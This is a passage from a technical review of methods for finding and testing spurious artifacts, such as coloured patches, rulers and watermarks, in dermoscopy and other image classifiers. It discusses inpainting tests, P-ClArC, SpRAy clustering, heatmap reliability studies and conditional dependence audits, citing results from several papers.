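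For the removal test, they needed something to put in place of the patch. A grey box would be easy, but the network had never seen grey boxes in training, so the prediction might change for that reason alone. They used inpainting instead, in which a neural network fills a hole with plausible pixels based on the surroundings:

1. They started with an inpainting network that others had trained on faces of celebrities.
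2. They trained it further on skin images without patches, by hiding random ellipses near the edge for it to fill in.
3. They took existing outlines of the patches and enlarged them slightly.
4. They inpainted the outlined areas in benign test images and compared the predictions before and after.

They enlarged the outlines because some didn't cover the whole patch. If a strip of colour remained, the inpainting network could continue it inwards and restore the patch.

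| | Patches pasted into malignant images | Patches painted out of benign images |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that moved away from the correct diagnosis | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Average change in probability | 0.462 | 0.268 |
| Diagnoses that changed | 69.5% | 21.1% |
| Correct diagnoses before | 88.6% | 99.9% |
| Correct diagnoses after | 19.1% | 78.8% |

The classifier correctly classified about 320 of the 361 malignant lesions before the patches were added and only 69 afterwards. Nauta and colleagues describe the 69.5% as a share of the lesions that were correctly classified at first, but the 251 newly missed lesions are 69.5% of all 361 and about 78% of the 320.

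The classifier depended less on patches to recognise benign lesions, since it still classified 78.8% of these images correctly with the patches painted out. It classified only 53.7% correctly among benign images that had never contained a patch. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur beside lesions that are more obviously harmless. Alternatively, the images with patches may share something else that the classifier has learned to use, such as a camera or a kind of lighting. A test for patches can't rule this out.

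Editing images separates the effect of an artifact from the effect of whatever accompanies it better than comparing groups does. Benign images with and without patches differ by 46 percentage points in the share classified correctly, but painting out the patches lowers that share by only 21 points. Conditional dependence tests can have the same difficulty as group comparisons because they compare unedited images with the same diagnosis.

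### Removing a direction inside the network

Researchers can't cut out and paste a bluish tint or a change in brightness. For such artifacts, they can change the activations inside the network instead. Anders and colleagues do this with projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which removes one direction from a layer's activations. They developed it to correct classifiers, but it can also serve as a test:

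1. Take the images in the suspicious cluster as examples with the artifact, and other images from the same class as examples without it.
2. Choose a layer, train a CAV on the two groups and scale it to length 1.
3. Check that the CAV stands for the artifact. To do this, replace all later layers with the linear classifier that produced the CAV, and run LRP from its output. The relevance should lie on the artifact.
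4. Set the amount of the CAV in each image's activations to the average for images without the artifact.
5. Compare the predictions before and after.

If $x$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the CAV, and $z$ is the average activation of the images without the artifact, the new activations are

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z$$

The first term removes the component along the CAV, and the second adds back the normal amount. Components orthogonal to the CAV don't change.

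In the toy network, for example, the hidden activations are (4, 3) for the image with the ruler and (3, 0) for the image without it, and the output is the first activation plus twice the second. With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), the image with the ruler scores 4.8 and the other scores 1.8. P-ClArC multiplies the difference, 3, by the CAV and subtracts the result, (1.8, 2.4), from the activations for the image with the ruler. That leaves (2.2, 0.6), and the output falls from 10 to 3.4, close to the output of 3 for the image without the ruler.

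The method doesn't require retraining the network, but it assumes that all useful features are orthogonal to the CAV. Pahde and colleagues (2025) call the failure of this assumption "collateral damage". In melanoma detection, for instance, the network's features for suspicious colours may overlap with those for natural skin tone. One remedy is to apply the projection only to images that seem to contain the artifact.

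#### The results on ISIC 2019

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on their VGG-16 and the coloured patches. After adding the patch CAV to the activations, as described in the previous section, they projected it out again. They recorded the average probability of the true diagnosis and of nevus:

| Layer | Probability of | Unaltered | CAV added | CAV added, then projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
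| Input | True diagnosis | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Input | Nevus | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | True diagnosis | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Nevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | True diagnosis | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 10 | Nevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At layers 4 and 10, P-ClArC almost completely restored the original predictions. This looks impressive, but the algebra guarantees most of it. If someone adds any amount $c$ of the CAV to the activations, the projection gives

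$$h(x + cv) = (I - vv^\top)x + c(v - vv^\top v) + vv^\top z = h(x)$$

because $v^\top v = 1$ for a list of length 1. The added part always disappears, even if the CAV stands for something other than patches. Anders and colleagues recognise that it isn't enough to remove the same CAV they added, which is why they also checked its effect on the nevus score and its heatmaps.

The last column therefore shows how P-ClArC affects predictions on ordinary images. Applying it at layer 4 or layer 10 lowers the probability of the true diagnosis by only 0.01, so there is little sign of unintended harm at those layers. Applying it at the input lowers the probability by 0.14.

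The same column provides no evidence that the network needs patches to recognise nevi. If it did, removing the patch direction should lower the probability of nevus for images with patches, but the average rose from 0.51 to 0.52. That average could hide a drop, because it covers all diagnoses and comes from training images. Results for held-out images of nevi with patches would answer the question better.

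### Copying real artifacts into other images

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues used CAV heatmaps to cut real artifacts out of some images and paste them into others. Nobody has to draw or outline artifacts such as rulers by hand, and the same cut-outs can be used with any network.

Pasting in patches or skin markers lowered the VGG-16's accuracy by similar amounts, although patches had received more than twice as much of the relevance. Either an artifact's share of relevance poorly predicts its effect on accuracy, or much of each drop comes from pasting anything at all into the image. Pasting in pieces of plain skin of the same shape would help distinguish these explanations, but the main results include no such control.

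Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the effect of patches. Patches should push predictions towards nevus, which is the correct diagnosis for about half of the images in ISIC 2019. The VGG-16's F1 score, which combines how many cases of a diagnosis the network finds with how often it is right when it predicts that diagnosis, fell from 73.9% to 59.7%. If that score gives every diagnosis equal weight, performance probably fell most on the rarer diagnoses. The number of melanomas the network missed after the researchers added a patch would be more informative.

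The same experiment is a stricter test of P-ClArC, because the artifact is in the pixels and the algebra no longer guarantees success. Pahde and colleagues tried it on the coloured patches and on the planted words "Clever Hans":

| Network | Accuracy with a patch pasted in | Same, with P-ClArC | Accuracy with the planted text | Same, with P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 73.0% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
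| ResNet-18 | 76.8% | 75.9% | 35.6% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.1% | 80.4% | 30.2% | 29.8% |

All three networks clearly relied on the planted text, but P-ClArC didn't improve the accuracy of any of them. The ResNet-18 could classify images without the text, since its accuracy rose to 75.7% when the researchers retrained its last layer with a penalty for using the text. The CAV probably captured only part of what the network used. So a classifier may still use an artifact even if projecting out the artifact's CAV leaves the predictions unchanged.

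### Unnatural edits and hidden evidence

A pasted object may have hard edges or the wrong lighting, and the network may react to its unnatural appearance. Nauta and colleagues provide a way to estimate this effect. They trained a second classifier on the same data after painting the patches out of the training images. This classifier could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions, unless the inpainting missed some. But when they pasted patches into the malignant test images, 33.5% of its diagnoses changed, and the share of malignant lesions it recognised fell from 83.9% to 51.2%. They think the patches may have been too unlike anything in its training data.

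Subtracting this from the original classifier's 69.5% leaves 36 percentage points for the learned link between patches and benign lesions. This is probably an underestimate, because the original classifier's training data included about 7,000 patches, so their unfamiliarity would have affected it less. The learned link could therefore account for between about half and nearly all of the changed diagnoses.

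The removal test largely avoids this problem because it starts with patches that were already in the images. Painting them out changed 21.1% of the original classifier's diagnoses but only 0.6% of the second classifier's. This is the study's clearest evidence that the original classifier had learned to use patches, even though the 69.5% figure is larger.

An edit can also hide part of the lesion or other useful skin. Nauta and colleagues discarded images in which the patch obviously overlapped the lesion. They also inpainted the exact area that each pasted patch had covered. This changed the predictions much less than the patch did, so the loss of that skin doesn't explain the missed cancers.

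To check the inpainting itself, they filled random ellipses in test images that had no patches. The original classifier's sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it recognised) fell from 90.2% to 87.0%, and the share of benign lesions it classified correctly rose from 53.7% to 55.9%. They then examined images where the predicted probability of malignancy had dropped by 0.2 or more. The ellipse covered part of the lesion in many of these images. It covered ruler marks in a few, which suggests that the classifier used rulers as a sign of malignancy. Some of the drops had no obvious cause.

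Inpainting can create a new artifact if researchers also use it to correct the training data. Only benign images had patches to paint out, so a network could learn that traces of inpainting mean a lesion is benign. Nauta and colleagues found little evidence of this, but their results leave some doubt. Random inpainting lowered sensitivity by 7.5 percentage points for the classifier trained on corrected data, compared with 3.2 for the original. They suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training data if this becomes a problem.

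### CAVs that stand for something else

A CAV represents whatever separates the two groups of example images. Anders and colleagues wanted a CAV for the rounded corners on some pictures in ImageNet's stole class. All of these pictures showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the CAV represented the stole as well as the corners. Projecting it out at layer 4 removed the corners, but projecting it out at layer 10 mainly removed the stole, which is the object the network is supposed to recognise.

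They had a similar problem with a network that classified faces as male or female. Shirt collars were common in the pictures of men and rare in those of women, so they learned the collar CAV from pictures of men only. That CAV also responded to uncovered ears. It worked less well on pictures of women, and in one it seemed to detect long hair as a collar.

Coloured patches could cause the same problem. A patch CAV learned from nevi may be inaccurate for melanomas, where a mistake is most dangerous. One way to check is to paste patches into some melanoma images and see whether the CAV heatmaps still highlight them.

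How researchers compute the CAV also matters. For a projection, estimating how the artifact changes the activations can work better than using the weights of a linear classifier. In their simplest example, Anders and colleagues used the difference between the average activations with and without the artifact. In the toy network, this difference is (1, 3), or about (0.32, 0.95) after scaling to length 1. Projecting it out turns (4, 3) into exactly (3, 0), and the output becomes 3 instead of 3.4. A linear classifier is still a good choice for finding more images with the artifact, as Pahde and colleagues did.

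Random directions are a useful comparison. When Anders and colleagues projected out the learned CAV, accuracy on coloured test digits improved, while projecting out a random direction made it much worse. The same check on ISIC images would show whether the patch CAV has a more specific effect than other directions.

### A minimum set of controls

A negative result means little unless the test can detect an artifact that a classifier uses. To check this, researchers can train a classifier to depend on the artifact. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes a way to do this with 35,574 ISIC images. The researchers removed benign images with surgical markings and added altered copies of malignant images with markings, so that markings strongly predicted malignancy. They did the same for rulers. They were studying how to remove bias, but a classifier like this can also show whether an insertion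 test works. If a drawn ruler has no effect on a classifier that relies on rulers, the drawing isn't good enough.

For an artifact that researchers can cut out or paste in, a reasonable minimum is:

1. **Expert review.** Ask a dermatologist whether the shared feature could have diagnostic meaning.
2. **Paired predictions on held-out images.** Compare each image with its edited version. For each diagnosis, report the average change, its direction and the number of diagnoses that switched.
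3. **A neutral edit of the same size.** Paste or inpaint plain skin in the same place, to measure the effect of covering that area.
4. **Removal as well as insertion.** Remove the artifact from images that already contain it, and inpaint an equal area elsewhere in those images for comparison.
5. **A classifier that never saw the artifact.** Train it on the same data without the artifact, and repeat the insertion test to estimate how much of the effect comes from unfamiliarity.
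6. **A classifier that depends on the artifact.** Use it to check that the test can detect reliance.

For artifacts without an outline, such as a tint, researchers can change the colour of the whole image instead of pasting or inpainting. If they use a CAV, they should check its heatmaps for more than one diagnosis and compare its effect with that of random directions.

Pasting in a ruler may change many predictions even when painting out real rulers changes few. The pasted rulers may look unnatural, or the classifier may have enough other evidence in the images that already had rulers. The classifier trained without rulers can help distinguish these explanations. If the pasted rulers change its predictions just as much, the insertion result is probably due to the editing.

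## Missed artifacts, false alarms and misleading heatmaps

An insertion test can confirm or weaken a suspicion, but it can't help with an artifact that never formed a cluster. Clustering can also group images that contain no artifact, and a heatmap can highlight an object that the classifier hardly uses. Most evidence on these errors comes from digits, photographs and X-rays, often with artifacts that researchers planted so they would know what the method should find.

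### Artifacts with a low separability score

To test how well the separability score τ identifies artifacts a network has learned, Anders and colleagues made ten versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each version, they tinted about 20% of the images of one digit, left all other images white, and trained a small network on the result.

They then tinted every validation image. If a network has learned that a tint means 3, it will now classify many other digits as 3s. The networks classified 98% to 99% of ordinary digits correctly.

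τ was high for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For five of these digits, the networks classified fewer than 30% of the tinted images correctly, so the high scores pointed to real reliance. The exception was 1, where the heatmaps split clearly although the tint caused comparatively little confusion. A low τ was correct for 2 and 4, whose networks had barely learned the tint. It was wrong for 8. That network often classified tinted digits as 8s, but its τ was close to zero.

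Anders and colleagues don't explain why the clustering missed the tint. It may have done so because they kept only two eigenvectors and always divided the heatmaps into two clusters. If the heatmaps of 8s vary more with something else, such as slant, the difference between tinted and white 8s may only appear in a later eigenvector. An analyst can check this by keeping more eigenvectors and by clustering latent relevances as well. The tint should also have been easy to find because it appeared only on 8s, whereas many artifacts in dermoscopy images occur with several diagnoses.

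It might seem simpler to skip the heatmaps and look for unusual activations. Security researchers do this to find backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding a small trigger to images of other classes and changing their labels. If $a_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, $\bar{a}$ is the average for its class, and $v$ is the direction in which the activations vary most, the outlier score is

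$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Anders and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a grey patch as the trigger. When they used the patch as a backdoor for the aeroplane class, the score separated the altered images perfectly (AUC 1.0). When they put it on 25% of the real aeroplanes instead, the AUC was barely above chance. Patched aeroplanes are harder to detect because they have all the usual features of their class, unlike a frog labelled as an aeroplane. However, the second network classified only 49.1% of unaltered images correctly and may not have relied much on the patch, so the comparison doesn't establish that heatmaps would have done better.

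#### The check on ImageNet classes

Anders and colleagues also checked τ on natural artifacts. They took the 20 ImageNet classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 picked at random. They looked at the images in each class and decided whether the class contained a likely artifact. Then they calculated how well τ ranked the classes with an artifact above those without one, separately for each group.

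The AUC was high in the top group and close to chance in the other two. Anders and colleagues conclude that a high τ is an excellent indicator of an artifact, but that a class with a low τ may still contain one. An AUC can't be calculated for a group with no likely artifacts, so at least one of the 20 classes with the lowest τ must have had one.

The random group deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because the score ranked its classes no better than chance even though they covered the whole range of τ. τ therefore seems useful for picking a few extreme classes out of a thousand, but much less useful for ordering ordinary ones. The eight diagnoses in ISIC 2019 may not include an extreme class. The reference labels also recorded only the researchers' own judgement of what was in the images, not whether the network used it.

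### Clusters without an artifact

The swimming trunks class of ImageNet is an example of a false alarm. Anders and colleagues computed τ for its heatmaps and for the relevances from several inner layers, and τ was highest at layer 4. They then divided that layer's relevances into 32 clusters and ranked the clusters by their contribution to τ.

The top cluster contained similar pictures of swimming trunks, and the researchers saw no artifact in them. The second cluster was similar. They found a problem in the third, where every picture showed a man's bare upper body. Upper bodies often appear with swimming trunks, but a network shouldn't treat them as evidence of trunks. An analyst who checked only the top cluster would have concluded that the class had no artifacts.

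The choice of layer also mattered. The laptop and mountain bike classes separated best at the input, where the top mountain bike cluster had a distinctive grey border and a watermark. The border and watermark are simple patterns in fixed places, while an upper body varies in shape and position. Anders and colleagues suggest that more complex artifacts separate best at deeper layers. Their suggestion rests on a handful of classes, but it is a reason to repeat the clustering at more than one depth.

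Pathak and colleagues list high false positive rates among the limitations of unsupervised diagnostics that cluster heatmaps or relevances, but they don't give a figure. A general rate would be hard to state because it depends on how many unusual but valid subgroups a class contains.

Skin lesions have many rare but genuine features that could be mistaken for artifacts. Melanomas on the palms and soles, for example, can have pigment along the ridges of the skin, which produces parallel stripes that dermatologists regard as a strong warning sign. Such melanomas are rare in most collections, and a classifier that has learned the pattern would probably handle them differently from other melanomas. They could then form a small, dense cluster far from the rest, where SpRAy users expect to find artifacts. An engineer who saw regular stripes in every image might well mistake them for a camera fault.

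Clustering cannot show whether a feature is an artifact or a sign of disease, because a ruler and a rare sign of disease can both be good predictors within the dataset. Telling them apart requires medical knowledge of whether the disease produces the feature. If a team mistook the stripes for an artifact and trained the classifier to ignore them, the classifier would become worse at finding a dangerous and uncommon melanoma.

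It helps to show the dermatologist images from the cluster mixed with others of the same diagnosis, at first without heatmaps. If the dermatologist can describe what the cluster's images share before seeing the heatmaps, the description is less likely to be a rationalisation of the bright areas.

### Highlighted objects that may not matter

Sometimes the cluster does contain an artifact and the heatmaps highlight it, but it has little effect on the predictions. Anders and colleagues found such a watermark in the garbage truck class. When they pasted it into every validation image from 100 classes, accuracy hardly changed, which they call "somewhat surprising". The puzzle-piece pattern from the jigsaw class, by contrast, made accuracy collapse. The watermark may still raise the garbage truck score a little without changing which class ranks first.

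People often conclude from a heatmap's highlight alone that the classifier relies on the highlighted area. Stieler (2021), in *Towards Domain Specific Explainable AI*, shows explanations for a skin classifier in which the important areas for a nevus lay outside the lesion, and calls this "a fatal correlation". Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether this inference is justified, basing their test on the horse watermark of Lapuschkin and colleagues.

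#### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the data with a translucent logo:

- a linked version, with the logo on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- a balanced version, with the logo on half of each
- a version with no logo

They used five random splits of each version and trained five networks on each split. The AUCs confirm that the networks trained on linked data had learned to use the logo:

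| Training data | Tested on linked data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without the logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No logo | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

They then made heatmaps for every test image, once with the logo and once without it. For each heatmap they calculated the relative importance of the watermark area (RIW), which is the average relevance of a pixel in that area divided by the average for the whole picture. With $R_i$ for the relevance of pixel $i$, $W$ for the set of logo pixels and $D$ for the number of pixels in the picture,

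$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |R_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |R_i|}$$

The logo covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12% of the picture. At an RIW of 2, it therefore receives 24% of the relevance.

If heatmaps mainly reflect what a network has learned, RIW should be much higher for networks trained on linked data than for those trained on balanced data. Instead, it was around 2 for images with the logo and around 1 for images without it, whichever data the network had trained on. For the linked and balanced networks together, Clark and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained:

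| Heatmap method | Explained by the logo's presence in the image | Explained by the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |
| Edge filter, with no network | 39% | 0% |

LRP-ε is the basic rule with a small number added to the denominator, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. The edge filter marks abrupt changes in brightness. Its output resembled the heatmaps, so Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly reflect how conspicuous an object is. The results were equivalent when the logo's position varied.

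#### Why an ignored object can receive relevance

One reason for this has been known for some time in statistics. A network may need an uninformative part of the picture to clean up an informative part. Suppose the logo adds 3 to the value of every pixel it covers. Pixel 1 lies on the animal, whose own signal is 2, so its value is 5. Pixel 2 lies on an empty background and has the value 3. A network can recover the signal by subtracting:

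$$f = x_1 - x_2 = 5 - 3 = 2$$

LRP gives pixel 1 a relevance of 5 and pixel 2 a relevance of −3. Without the logo, the pixels are 2 and 0, and the output is still 2. Pixel 2 receives a lot of relevance even though the logo makes no difference to the prediction. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. In dermoscopy, a network might use the skin around a lesion in this way to correct for the colour of the lamp, and training it to ignore that skin could make it less accurate.

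However, suppression can't be the main explanation for the results. Networks trained without the logo had no training signal for subtracting it, yet they had the highest RIW. Their high RIW may partly reflect real sensitivity to an unfamiliar object, since their AUC fell from 89.8% to 84.7% on the linked data.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour coding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well. But the logo now lowered RIW instead of raising it with LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, while it still raised RIW with LRP-αβ and Deconvolution.

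The LRP formula suggests why. Under the basic rule, a pixel's share of the relevance is proportional to its value, so a pixel with the value 0 gets none. If black has the value 0, the dark rim of a dermatoscope can't receive any relevance, however much the classifier relies on it. Many programs subtract an average colour from the image first, which gives a medium tone the value 0 instead. Anders and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate rule for the input layer that accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values. An analyst should find out which colour has the value 0 before concluding that a classifier ignores something.

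#### How far the result reaches

The study is strong evidence against treating a highlighted object as proof that the classifier relies on it, but weaker evidence against SpRAy. Clark and colleagues used absolute values, whereas SpRAy normally keeps the sign. Without the sign, a logo that counted for "dog" in every picture looked the same as one that counted for "dog" in half of them and "cat" in the rest. They tested one kind of small network with default settings, and didn't try the combination of LRP rules that Anders and colleagues used. They acknowledge that they controlled only the logo, not the other information in the pictures.

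The original horse result also holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it on altered photographs. A purely visual effect should have produced watermark clusters for both of their classifiers, but only the Fisher vector classifier had them. It also would not explain why the patch cluster found by Pahde and colleagues broke up once the network had learned to ignore patches.

Heatmaps evidently contain some information about the network, mixed with a lot of information about the picture. Clark and colleagues looked for the main pattern of variation across all heatmaps of images with the logo, though they didn't cluster the heatmaps. The logo was clearly visible in that pattern for every training version and every method. SpRAy might therefore produce a distinct logo cluster even for those networks that had learned to ignore the logo.

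A simple control is to repeat the clustering on the images themselves and on edge-filtered copies. If the same ruler images group together in all three analyses, the cluster provides little evidence about the classifier. A better control is to train a second network on data in which rulers are equally common with every diagnosis. If its heatmaps form the same cluster, only testing the original classifier on altered images can show whether it relies on rulers.

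### Earlier experiments with planted artifacts

Earlier work had already questioned whether heatmaps can reveal unknown artifacts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. They counted a network as reliant on the artifact if adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class where it had been planted. They counted a network as normal if fewer than 10% moved, for every class and every artifact.

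They then compared the heatmaps of images containing the tag with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the task and method. The normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.41 and 0.81. With plain gradient heatmaps of dog photographs, the normal network scored slightly higher than the reliant one, at 0.76 against 0.71. Clark and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm four years later.

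Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some of them knew which artifacts to watch for and others didn't. The median ratings for the reliant classifier were:

| Explanation shown | Participants who didn't know about the artifacts | Participants who knew |
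|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Only those who knew about the artifacts and saw CAV-based concept scores rated it below the middle of the scale.

These participants saw explanations of individual predictions, while an analyst using SpRAy sees a group of similar explanations side by side, which should make a shared tag easier to spot. The paper's most pessimistic measure also assumes that the available images don't contain the artifact, but SpRAy normally runs on the training data, which do contain it. The assumption fits a hospital that buys a classifier and can test it only on its own images.

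In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that heatmaps can contain useful information that people don't notice. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on simple drawings of shapes. They trained a separate classifier to tell which kind of network a single explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from 60 networks it hadn't seen, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

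With heatmaps, it was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe, and 72% for noise across the whole image. On images of the affected class without the artifact, it was right 84%, 90% and 86% of the time, so the heatmaps of a network that relied on the artifact differed even on images without it.

This gives some support to analysing heatmaps by computer, as SpRAy does. But the classifier had learned from dozens of networks already labelled by whether they relied on that artifact. Someone searching for an unlisted artifact has one network and no labels, and a clustering algorithm may group the heatmaps by something other than the artifact.

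The choice of explanation method also matters. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, added hospital tags, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart. They looked only at images where the artifact reversed the prediction, and measured how many of its pixels were in the top 10% of the heatmap. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, gave similar results whether or not the training data had contained the artifact. SHAP, which estimates how much each region of the image contributes to the prediction, was the best of the methods for existing networks. It was excellent for tags but had trouble with the bright lines.

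The most balanced results came from Attri-Net, a classifier that generates a map for each disease and bases its prediction on that map. In a follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), a summary image for the whole enlarged-heart class clearly shows the planted text. The text is also faintly visible in the summary for oedema (a build-up of fluid), although the researchers hadn't added it to that class. They suggest this is because the two conditions tend to occur together. When they trained the network with guidance on which parts of the image to use, the text disappeared from the summaries. The summaries address part of the earlier criticism because nobody has to go through individual heatmaps. However, the method requires a new classifier and can't be used to examine an existing one.

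Neither Sun and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues tested LRP. None of these studies clustered the heatmaps, so they don't show how often clustering would have revealed the planted artifacts.

### Colour and lighting shifts without a location

A heatmap can highlight the edges of a tag, but a colour cast or lighting change affects every pixel, so even an accurate heatmap may highlight only the lesion. Adebayo and colleagues found that all the heatmap methods they tested struggled to reveal reliance on a blurred background. Concept scores also failed for blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

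Clark and colleagues ran a second experiment on lighting, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the version that linked lighting to class, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks learned this shortcut, and their AUC fell from 96.8% on similar data to 64.3% when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes.

The researchers coded each picture as hue, lightness and saturation, which let them measure how much relevance went to lightness. With four of the five methods, lightness's share was higher for bright pictures and lower for dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness. Only Deconvolution behaved as one would hope, giving more relevance to lightness in both the darkened and the brightened pictures, and only for networks that had learned the shortcut.

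In a dermoscopy collection, heatmaps from a clinic with brighter lamps could form a cluster even if the classifier ignores brightness. The analyst can look for this by comparing the average colour and brightness of each cluster, and by checking whether most of its images come from one camera or clinic. If they do, the analyst can then shift the colours of other images by the same amount and see whether the predictions change.

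*Spectral Occlusion* (Schmeisser, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation method that can attribute a prediction to colours or textures that overlap or are spread over the image. Ordinary occlusion hides one region of an image at a time and records how the prediction changes. Spectral occlusion manipulates the image's spectrum instead. On skin lesion images, it scored 0.38 higher on average than established methods on a measure called explanation Sensitivity.

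This could reveal a bluish tint as a separate cause of a prediction. Suppose the predicted probability of melanoma for an image is 0.80. If it drops to 0.45 without the blue tones and to 0.78 without the fine texture, the prediction depends mostly on the blue tones. An analyst could record these changes for every image and cluster them instead of heatmaps, though Schmeisser and colleagues present the method as a way to explain predictions, not to search for artifacts.

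Like other edits, removing the blue tones could change the prediction because the picture looks unnatural. The blue could also come from a blue-white veil over the lesion rather than a tinted lamp. Changing the colour separately inside and outside the lesion would help to tell the two apart.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| τ is low, but adding a suspected artifact changes many predictions | The clustering missed the artifact, as with the digit 8 | Keep more eigenvectors and clusters, and try latent relevances from several layers |
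| No small cluster stands apart | The artifact may be so common that it forms the main group | Open every cluster, including the largest |
| The most separate cluster looks valid | It is a genuine subgroup, as with the swimming trunks | Continue to the next clusters before clearing the class |
| The images in a cluster share an unfamiliar pattern | It may be a rare sign of disease | Ask a dermatologist before changing the classifier |
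| Heatmaps highlight a ruler, but removing it changes little | The ruler is conspicuous, or the network uses it to correct other pixels | Compare with a network trained on data where rulers are equally common with every diagnosis |
| The same cluster appears when the images or their edges are clustered | The cluster reflects what the pictures look like | Rely on tests with altered images, not on the cluster |
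| A dark rim never receives relevance | Its pixels may have the value 0 | Check the colour coding and use an LRP rule made for the input layer |
| Clusters differ in overall colour or brightness | Cameras or lamps differ, whether or not the classifier uses the difference | Compare clinics and cameras, then shift the colours of other images |

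## What discovery adds to audits that start from a list of artifacts

An auditor can avoid the ambiguity of clusters by naming the artifacts first and testing the classifier for each one. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, carried out such a predefined-artifact audit on two successful designs for skin lesion classifiers. They tested twelve features:

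- four from a version of the ABCD rule, which a good classifier might be expected to use: asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures
- four known sources of bias: the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and coloured patches
- four that should be almost useless for diagnosis: the lesion's angle in the picture, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's number in the ISIC archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigns to the lesion's outline

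### How the test works

A simple correlation between patches and predictions would prove little. Every image with a patch is benign, so even a classifier that used only the lesion would predict "benign" more often when there is a patch. Reimers and colleagues therefore ask whether predictions still vary with the feature among images that have the same diagnosis. If $X$ is the feature, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Y$ the true diagnosis, they conclude that the classifier uses the feature if

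$$X \not\perp\!\!\!\perp \hat{Y} \mid Y$$

which means that $X$ and $\hat{Y}$ are dependent given $Y$. The reasoning is that two variables can depend on each other only if one affects the other or they have a common cause. The diagnosis is a common cause of the feature and the prediction. Holding it fixed leaves the classifier as the only possible link, provided that the feature is independent of everything else in the image.

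They used three tests, because each can miss something:

- Partial correlation subtracts the average for each diagnosis from the feature and from the prediction, then correlates what is left.
- The fast conditional independence test checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable from the other.
- The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) checks whether images with similar feature values also have similar predictions.

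Partial correlation is the easiest to follow. Suppose patches cover 0%, 0%, 20% and 20% of four benign images, and the classifier gives these images melanoma probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0. Two melanomas without patches get 0.70 and 0.90. Subtracting the averages for each diagnosis leaves patch areas of −10, −10, 10, 10, 0 and 0, and probabilities of 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15, −0.10 and 0.10. Their squared correlation is 0.57, so patch area explains 57% of the variation in probability that remains after accounting for diagnosis. To test whether a result could be chance, Reimers and colleagues shuffled the values a thousand times and required the real figure to exceed 99% of those from the shuffled data.

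Partial correlation only detects straight-line relationships. HSIC also detects others:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2} \, \text{tr}(K H L H)$$

Here $m$ is the number of images. $K$ is a table of similarities between the images' feature values, and $L$ is a table of similarities between their predictions, both calculated after subtracting the averages for each diagnosis. $H$ centres the tables.

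For dermoscopic structures, HSIC was positive for 20 of the 23 predictors in the audit, and partial correlation for only four. Reimers and colleagues suggest that a lesion with many different structures is harder to classify, which makes predictions less certain without favouring a particular diagnosis. They counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests were positive.

### What the audit found

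Of the 23 predictors, nine detect melanoma and six detect seborrheic keratosis, and these 15 were trained on ISIC 2017 data. The other eight are the outputs, one per diagnosis, of five small networks trained with the code of the team that won the ISIC 2019 challenge.

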